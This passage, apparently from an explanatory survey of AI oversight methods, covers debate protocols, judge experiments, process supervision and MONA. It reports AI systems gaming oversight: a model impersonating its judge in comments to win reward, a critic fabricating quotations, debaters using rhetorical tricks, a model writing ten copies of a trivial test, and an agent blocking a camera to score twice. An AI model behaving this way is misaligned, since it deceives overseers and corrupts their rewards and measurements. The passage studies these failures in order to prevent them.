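There must be a limit because a checker has to tell whether people would agree with everything the claimant says or would reject a few small claims, just enough to overturn the conclusion. It can do this only by asking about one of those few claims. If it asks too few questions, there is always some set of claims that would overturn the conclusion and that it would probably miss. The challenger's predictions of what people would say also count toward the limit. The limit therefore applies to doubly-efficient debate too, because the challenger has to examine the whole argument even though the judge rules only once.

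If the judge were a computer program, the debaters could sometimes do better by using its code, as some famous results in computer science do. Nobody has the code for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods could be adapted to it, but they hope that some weaker assumption about how people judge will help. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that one debater is enough in two situations. In the first, the conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong, which is a special case of the same stability condition. In the second, the judge's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, though there is no obvious reason to expect people's opinions to follow one.

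### When the judge is wrong

The theorems are about the rules of a game, so a developer would need to know more before relying on a system trained to play it. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To argue that the system is safe, the company would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that the system will stay honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim, and only if the judge is reliable.

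In most of these proofs, a small claim counts as true if the judge would say it is. So at best the protocols reach the conclusion that follows from the judge's opinions, and that conclusion may be wrong if the opinions are.

If the judge makes even a few random mistakes, a single loss no longer proves that a claimant is dishonest. For example, if the judge wrongly rules against an honest claimant 1% of the time, that claimant has about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 runs. The overseer could instead compare how often claimants lose, since an honest one would lose about 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. But telling those rates apart takes several times as many runs and requires knowing how often the judge errs.

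Repetition doesn't help against consistent mistakes. If the judge always gets a certain kind of claim wrong, a dishonest debater can base its argument on such claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. Irving and colleagues were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested a majority vote among several judges, though the judges may share the bias.

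Debaters may also be able to cause judges to make mistakes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

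The effect might be smaller in real debates. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed the tricks out. The readers also had to weigh a whole case, whereas padding would probably do little to change someone's mind about a single fact, such as which version of a library is running.

### Questions that don't break into small claims

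A judge can sometimes rule on a claim without understanding the words in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a long mathematical proof that ends with a dispute over whether one statement follows from three others. The statements are about "free functors", but a judge who has never heard of them may still see that the logic is sound. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy. The unease is justified, because an argument can look logical and still depend on what its words mean.

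Other knowledge may not reduce to steps. Barnes and Christiano believe experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A doctor who has treated thousands of patients may be right to distrust a dose without being able to say why. An AI system that has learned from millions of records could be in the same position. The protocols cannot reward it for being right unless it can produce an argument that ends in claims the judge can assess.

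The hospital committee may face this problem with its insulin program. If nobody has the idea that explains why the rules work, a debate about why they work may never reach anything the committee can judge. A debate about a particular patient is more likely to, because it can end with a dose, a glucose reading and a known fact about the patient's kidneys.

### Correct arguments that lose

Li and colleagues defend the limit on sensitivity by saying that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on many uncertain judgements and fails if any of them is wrong. This is a sensible general rule. If an argument needs 99 independent claims to be true and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

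But some true conclusions can only be supported by arguments that fail if any step fails. Mathematical proofs are usually like this, and a correct proof split into 99 necessary steps would lose under these rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and use debate for the rest. That would help with proofs but not with a long chain of uncertain claims about the world.

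The committee's most important question, whether the new rules are safe for every kind of patient, has this difficult form. The claim that most patients do better under the rules is easier to defend because, like the claim about the papers, it can survive a few mistakes. If a debater divides patients into 99 kinds and argues that the rules are safe for each, one mistake loses the debate even if the rules are safe for all of them, because the opposing side needs only one convincing example.

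A debater could offer several independent pieces of evidence about each kind of patient, so that the case for safety holds even if a few of them are worthless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for code, where the code's author can supply enough tests that no single one has to be reliable. The hospital probably has such evidence for common kinds of patient. For a rare combination of illnesses, it may have only two or three old records, and debate cannot produce more.

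## Debate in experiments

To test whether debate helps, researchers need questions whose answers they already know and a judge who knows less than the debaters. They have created this knowledge gap in three main ways: hiding a text from the judge, choosing a subject the judge has never studied, or using a less capable AI model as the judge. Debate has often helped with one kind of gap but not with another.

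Most of these experiments use free-form debate, in which the debaters argue more or less as they like and don't have to split their claims into parts. The theorems about structured protocols therefore don't cover it. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study its limits as an oversight method in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### When the judge cannot see the text

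The first experiments used questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for competing answers and showed the arguments to judges who had not read the whole story. One or two turns of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters, let the debates run longer, and showed the judge only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which one person defended an assigned answer.

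Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate, while AI judges answered 48% and 76% correctly. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because a more persuasive adviser is usually a danger when it argues alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* similarly reports that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not.

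These are good results, but the gap between the debaters and the judge was a rather easy kind. The debaters knew more only because they had read the story, and a judge can understand a quotation from a story at once. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that debate helped partly by finding the evidence for the judge. The hospital committee can already read every line of its insulin program, so finding the relevant line for them would not be enough.

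Giving the judge a way to check facts can make its decisions worse, even when it cannot read the text being debated. In a 2026 test, two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, with one copy defending a wrong answer. The judge had not read the descriptions of the continents, but could check with another copy of the model whether they supported a particular statement. When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates if the judge was allowed no checks, 8.8% with one check and 9.4% with two. With 20 checks the judge made no mistakes, though in only 39 debates. A much smaller judge was wrong 18.6% of the time with no checks and 26.1% with two.

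The larger judge mostly went wrong because the copy answering its questions made mistakes. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the copy answered no, which made an honest debater look like a liar. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. People make the same mistake, as when a committee member trusts a debater after finding one citation accurate, even though the citation doesn't bear on the dispute.

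### When the judge does not know the subject

A judge who lacks expertise may not understand the evidence even when they can see it. Researchers at New York University tried to create this harder case by asking people who had never programmed to judge debates about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and could search the web before deciding which output was correct.

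The researchers ran two small pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in 80% of debates in both pilots. They were right in 100% of consultancies in the pilot with easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser, and in 90% in the pilot with harder questions and Claude 3 Opus as the adviser.

The samples are far too small to show that a second debater makes things worse, and the team drew a different conclusion. If a dishonest consultant almost never fools a layperson, debate has nothing to protect against, so the experiment can't test it. The models were bad at defending wrong answers. One had to explain why a function that counts sentences beginning with "I" would count one in "Hello world", and appealed to the code's "metaphorical analysis". Another stated that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus often refused to argue for answers it identified as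 wrong, and on harder questions the models defending the right answer also made many mistakes.

The team dropped the project for these reasons. Judges also rarely used the search engine, and when they did, they searched for things like a single variable name. That matters because a highly capable liar could invent perfectly consistent rules for the programming language, which only an outside source would expose.

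Later experiments covered topics on which many people already hold mistaken beliefs. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to assess claims about COVID-19. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

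Carro and colleagues, whose consultancy results appear earlier, also had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge read one debate with three short speeches per side. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy had made no difference.

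That is a real improvement on what people believed beforehand, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so judges would have appeared to improve even if they had guessed at random after the debate. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, looks more promising, since it raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

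AI judges gained much less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Their accuracy was already high, so it had little room to improve. Panels of AI judges did not help. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, correct judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often than incorrect ones did. The pattern reversed on panels of different models.

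### When the judge is a weaker model

Researchers can run thousands of debates if the judge is also an AI model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* did this with questions about mathematics, coding, logic, images, and texts that the judge couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy, but when no information was hidden from the judge, debate gave mixed results compared with a judge answering alone.

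Comparing debate with a judge working alone is more important than comparing it with consultancy. A consultant with an assigned answer argues for the wrong answer half the time, so it can easily leave a judge worse off than having no adviser. Debate can then beat consultancy merely by reducing the judge's accuracy less.

In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not use assigned answers. Instead, a proposer solves a problem, a critic decides whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution and nobody criticises it. The results were more favourable to debate than those of an earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

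They score judges by a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. Suppose 60.8% of solutions are right and a judge accepts all of them. F1 combines precision, the share of the solutions a judge calls right that really are, with recall, the share of the right solutions that the judge calls right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For right solutions, this judge's precision is 0.608 and its recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.756. For wrong solutions, F1 is 0 because the judge never identifies one. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.378 out of a possible 1.

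The table gives macro-F1 for each pair of models. In the first column of results, the judge sees only the proposed solution.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
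| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

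Elasky and colleagues report that debate improved on consultancy in the first five rows but not in the last three. The gain in the fifth row disappears when the baseline is a judge who sees only the solution (0.746 against 0.750), because consultancy had made that judge worse and debate only reversed the decline. Against this stricter baseline, debate clearly helped three of the eight pairs, helped a fourth a little, and either did nothing for the rest or made them slightly worse.

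Where debate did help, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. In three pairs that Elasky and colleagues examined closely, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. Developers who use the verdicts as rewards should most want to avoid accepting wrong solutions, because doing so trains a system to produce bad work. However, the size of the gain depends on how the prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen models on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

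Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be past some level of ability to gain from debate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, similarly found that judges in debates did better as their general ability rose. But a judge's ability to solve the problems poorly predicted whether it gained. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and gained a great deal, while the smaller gpt-oss model could solve 59% of the coding problems and gained nothing.

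The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones was a better guide to which pairs would benefit. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, as optimists about verification would expect, but this did not predict the benefit. If the judge can check as well as the critic, the critic has nothing to add. This explanation fits the pairs on which Elasky and colleagues first tested it, but there were only five.

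### Is it a debate if the critic can agree?

When the results appeared online, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, said the method did not sound like adversarial debate. He said it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an AI judge with extra help. He thought research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case.

Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. They let the critic choose its side so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair, and they hope to train models in both kinds of game. In Irving and colleagues' original debate game, both systems could also give the same answer, but the critic in these experiments has nothing to gain from misleading the judge. The experiments therefore show what a weak judge can get from a second opinion that is usually sincere, but are not evidence about an AI system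 that is trying to make a bad answer win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, see the adversarial incentive as a problem, because a debater rewarded for persuading the judge may have reasons to depart from the truth.

Michael also worried that macro-F1 favours debate. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts 50% of all solutions at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so it could score worse for that reason alone.

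Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a flaw in the preprint and checked how much it mattered. For the larger Qwen models on code, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the real difference of 14. They also tried Youden's J, which adds the share of right solutions accepted to the share of wrong solutions rejected and subtracts 1, so that any random judge scores 0. The five gains over consultancy remained significant. In plain accuracy, they ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. Michael's objection to the measure was reasonable but does not account for the results, while his objection to the design still stands.

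### Checking the critic or copying it

A judge who gains from a debate may have checked the critic's objection or just believed it. Elasky and colleagues looked for signs of checking in the transcripts, such as whether the judge worked through the problem itself. When judges in the three pairs that gained in the first study reached the right verdict, they had done this 78–100% of the time, with or without a critic. For the smaller gpt-oss judge, the figure was 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it usually took the objection as testimony and summarised it instead of doing its own work.

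These rates, which make the stronger judges look conscientious, cover only correct verdicts. Testing whether judges resist a bad critic requires looking at the cases where the critic was wrong. Recall here is the share of cases of each kind that the judge got right.

| Debater / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
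| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

A judge that copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. A judge that ignored the critic would score about the same in both, except that critics tend to be wrong on problems that are also harder for judges. The real judges fall in between. Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit came from the critic's superior ability and that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", although it was instructed to work out the answer for itself.

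"Rubber stamping" is slightly too strong a term, since the larger Qwen judge still got nearly half of the cases right when its critic was wrong, but it also rejected some good advice. Suppose the judge is right about 87.5% of the time when the critic is right and about 46.6% of the time when the critic is wrong. If the critic is right in 85% of cases, the judge will be right in about 81%, so accepting the critic's answer would be more accurate than using the judge. The judge improves on the critic only if the critic is right less than about 79% of the time. A better critic can therefore raise the judge's score while the judge contributes less and less, as can also happen when people question a single AI adviser.

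The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they probably share some blind spots. Elasky and colleagues had not yet tested critics from other families when they published.

### Do rebuttals matter?

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, rebuttals added almost nothing, although in theory the back and forth of debate narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. For the pairs that gained in their first study, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. A solution plus one critique did as well as a full debate and cost less.

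Other results are more mixed. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write many solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each problem, then selected those that did best with the judge, to imitate training with less compute. Adding a rebuttal made the chosen solutions more accurate for coding problems and visual puzzles but less accurate for formal proofs in Lean. The study used only 28 problems.

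None of this refutes the theory, because the rebuttal rounds in Elasky and colleagues' experiment didn't narrow the dispute. Both sides spoke at the same time, and no rule required them to break a disputed claim down until one small piece was left. When debaters take turns, the order of speeches can also distort the outcome. An earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found a significant bias towards whichever side spoke second.

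### Training a model by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but for years almost nobody tried it with capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward was the verdict of a smaller, fixed model, as in RLHF but with an AI judge instead of people. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

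Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic, the same model in another role, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. The gain of about two percentage points over training without a critic is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when a model has started to get worse, so a method that doesn't require stopping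 training at the right moment is very useful.

The critic did not become honest, however. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge. Even with the limit, it learned to quibble with the wording of problems and almost never conceded, although some of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution it was criticising. A rebuttal helped in that case, perhaps because the solver could expose the fabrication, but the solver also started using capital letters and accusations.

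Wells and colleagues ran similar experiments at about the same time and also found that the solver became more accurate while the critic persuaded the judge with spurious objections. In one such run, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the solver could no longer answer.

If a developer only wants good solutions and will never use the critic, a dishonest critic may be tolerable as long as correct solutions are the hardest for it to argue against convincingly. The hospital committee is worse off because it wants to hear the critic's case before deciding. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In one of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions when it was rewarded using the answer key, but was slow to learn to convince the judge that they were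 wrong.

Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic also reduced the harm from selecting solutions that please a weak judge. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no clear difference, which raises the question of whether the two sides need to compete. A critic that developers never train against the solver might be enough, although frozen critics did not help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. When researchers trained language models on prover-estimator debate, one of the protocols designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, the theory's assumptions did not hold.

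### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers the researchers could look up or compute. Code can be tested, for example, and the mathematical problems Kenton and colleagues used each have a single numerical answer. A developer could reward correct answers to such questions directly and would not need debate. Debate is most needed for tasks such as designing an experiment or deciding whether a treatment is safe, where the judge has less to check claims against and may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one.

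Researchers can stage debates on questions whose answers they can't check, but they have trouble scoring them. In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, models debated subjective questions and preferred to defend whichever position suited the judge, even if they had favoured the other one beforehand. They were more persuasive when defending what they believed, yet in direct comparisons their arguments for the other side were rated as clearer and more relevant. The experiment could measure how persuasive the models were, but not whether the judge ended up closer to the truth.

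Nobody has trained a highly capable model by debate for a long time on open-ended work, so no one knows whether a word limit, or any other patch, would keep working as the debaters improve. Debate is even harder to study on claims that no human can settle because, as with sandwiching, someone must be able to check the judge's verdict. A method that works for a layperson judging programmers may also work for programmers judging a system that no programmer can follow, but nobody could check whether the programmers' verdicts were correct.

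## Supervising the steps instead of the result

Process supervision has somebody judge every step, whereas a debate directs the judge to one disputed point. Researchers use the term for three practices. In the first, a person or a model labels each step of a finished solution as right or wrong. In the second, an overseer approves a step as sensible before anyone knows what it will lead to. In the third, a reviewer reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and treats it as a record of the model's steps.

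The hospital committee could check each rule change in its insulin program for mistakes, decide in advance which kinds of change to reward, or read the AI system's notes. These practices guard against different problems, so evidence that one works doesn't do much to show that the others do.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In one word problem for schoolchildren, someone goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the student has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. A DeepMind model calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. The answer is correct, so anyone who checked only the answer would have given the model full marks despite the false step.

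Uesato, Kushman and colleagues measured how often a language model reaches the right answer through faulty steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a model in several ways on about 7,000 math word problems, then asked people to look for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer. The model made 96 attempts at each test problem, and its most common answer was taken as final unless a grader scored the attempts, in which case the scores decided.

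| What the model learned from | Wrong answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, plus a grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, plus a grader trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The models in the first two rows got about the same number of answers wrong, but the one that had learned only from final answers was much more likely to reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. These estimates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both reviewers had to object, and rise to 31.7% if one objection were enough.

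The lowest rate, 3.4%, came from a model that had learned from worked solutions and from a grader trained only on final answers. Such graders agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels they had been trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfying users might earn more reward by manipulating them.

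*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested step labels on a much larger scale at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder problems, and in most solutions they stopped at the first wrong step. A step-grader trained on these labels estimated the chance that each step was right, and these estimates were multiplied to score the whole solution. The highest-scoring of many attempts was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam and competition questions, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for attempts chosen by a grader trained on final answers.

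Step labels probably help because they show where a mistake is, not just that the final answer is wrong. The two graders were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. However, Lightman and colleagues scored the graders by final answers, so the 78.2% includes any solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

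In both studies, the people labelling steps had help that an overseer may lack. Uesato's reviewers could see a worked solution, and Lightman's could see the correct final answer. Nobody could give the hospital committee either for its insulin rules.

### Step-graders without human labels

Human labels are expensive, and people cannot label steps they do not understand. A common substitute is to have a model continue from a step many times and call the step good if some continuation reaches the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong step can pass this test, because a later step may make up for it. The test also requires knowing the right answer.

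*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Lean, the program that checked the Riemann proof. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean. Lean checks the formal steps in order, and the ordinary-language steps count as right up to the first failure and wrong from then on. A second model throws out proofs that failed only because of clumsy Lean code. This produced 152,005 labels without human labelling.

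A small model trained on these labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model reached 60.3% when trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. The test proofs came from the same process as the Lean labels, which gave the Lean-trained version an advantage, but it also did better on three of four outside tests.

The labels are error-prone. When another AI model re-examined 60 steps labeled as one of the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 26 (43%) to be sound. Often the mathematics was correct and only the Lean version had failed.

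Four leading commercial models each marked between 72% and 80% of the test proofs correctly, and all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect them to share fewer than one. Some of those 26 proofs may have bad labels, and others may be hard. But an overseer who took the four graders' agreement as strong confirmation would be making the same mistake that Goldman's novice makes about the guru's followers.

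### Better solvers are not always better checkers

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best model at solving problems is also the best at finding errors. It had models write proofs and also judge 888 proofs that mathematicians had already marked. The table shows four of the 11 results.

| Model | Undergraduate proofs solved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
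|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 82.5% | 66.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover but accepted most of the invalid proofs. Across all 11 models, better provers were generally better at rejecting bad proofs, so the two skills are related. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) also finds a strong but incomplete link. Some models solve a problem but miss the error in someone else's solution, and others do the reverse. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), however, concludes that solving ability has little bearing on finding errors in students' work.

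Training gives similar results. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their small model to solve 19,200 problems, it became no better at labelling steps (48.3%, against 48.2% before). Newer models are not always better at judging steps, either. Fan and colleagues report that o1-mini, an old OpenAI model, scored 87.9 on a widely used test of finding the first wrong step, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79.

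There is some evidence for optimism. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models were better at checking the steps of their own solutions than at getting those steps right. A model that marked every step correct would score the same on both measures, so the finding shows that the models caught some of their own errors, but not that they would make good overseers. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a stronger case, in which an AI checker went through olympiad solutions step by step and seldom missed a critical error. Running the checker again would very likely have caught any it missed.

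Repeated checking reduces careless misses, but it can also reject more valid proofs. Kong and colleagues built a grader that accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. Suppose a single check misses a certain flaw 40% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs. If the checks err independently, all eight will miss the flaw only about 0.07% of the time, but the grader will reject about a third of valid proofs.

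Strict step-by-step checking has a similar drawback. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares two methods on 21 difficult proofs. Judging each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. Checking each step, and tracing any outside result it relied on, caught all ten but failed to verify three valid proofs. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for an overseer who cares more about blocking bad work than losing good work, though 21 proofs are too few to measure it well.

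Graders do worse outside mathematics. Fan and colleagues also tested them on AI agents that search for information and use software tools. Their best trained grader found the agent's first error about 49% of the time, up from 44% before training. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that whether a single action was correct is often unclear in such tasks, so researchers have to estimate it from the final outcome, which means each step is still judged by the result.

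A step-grader, like human approval, is a flawed training target. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better.

### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Even accurate step scores may not prevent reward hacking if training also gives each step credit for what happens later. Suppose an overseer gives one action 5 points because it looks useful, and it leads to another 5 points later. A second action looks pointless and gets 1 point, but it sets up a trick that fools the final measurement and earns 20. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the trick because the second action totals 21 points and the first only 10.

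Farquhar and colleagues designed their method, MONA, to remove this incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training, a system in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises the average value of

r(s, a) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r is the reward, s₁, a₁ and so on are the situations and actions that follow, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later terms and adds a forecast in their place, so the system maximises

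rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what the action leads to. In the example, MONA compares 5 with 1 and reinforces the action that looked useful.

A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, because the overseer rewards the opening steps of any plan that looks promising. But training does not encourage it to learn a plan whose value the overseer cannot foresee. This holds even for a trick the overseer would not recognise as one, as long as the first step towards it looks no better than the alternatives.

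### Ten copies of one easy test

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a language model that wrote its own tests. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests, and another model rewarded it if the tests were valid and correct. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

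The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write easy tests because they made the second stage easier. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned any list unchanged. Every test was correct, and the program passed them all. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than the one trained with MONA on the measured reward, but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both models received the same rewards for the same behaviour, and their training differed only in whether success in the second stage also counted as credit for the tests written in the first. A developer without the held-back tests would have seen only the measured reward and preferred the model that was worse at programming.

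In another of their experiments, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can score twice if it blocks the camera first. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and a perfect forecast, it never cheated and did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed these figures from the original team's released data but did not repeat the training.

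A real overseer's forecasts would be imperfect, so Heath also ran small trials in which the approval came from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best trial, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that this is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The trials used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so with longer training the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat.

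### Why the overseer must not look ahead

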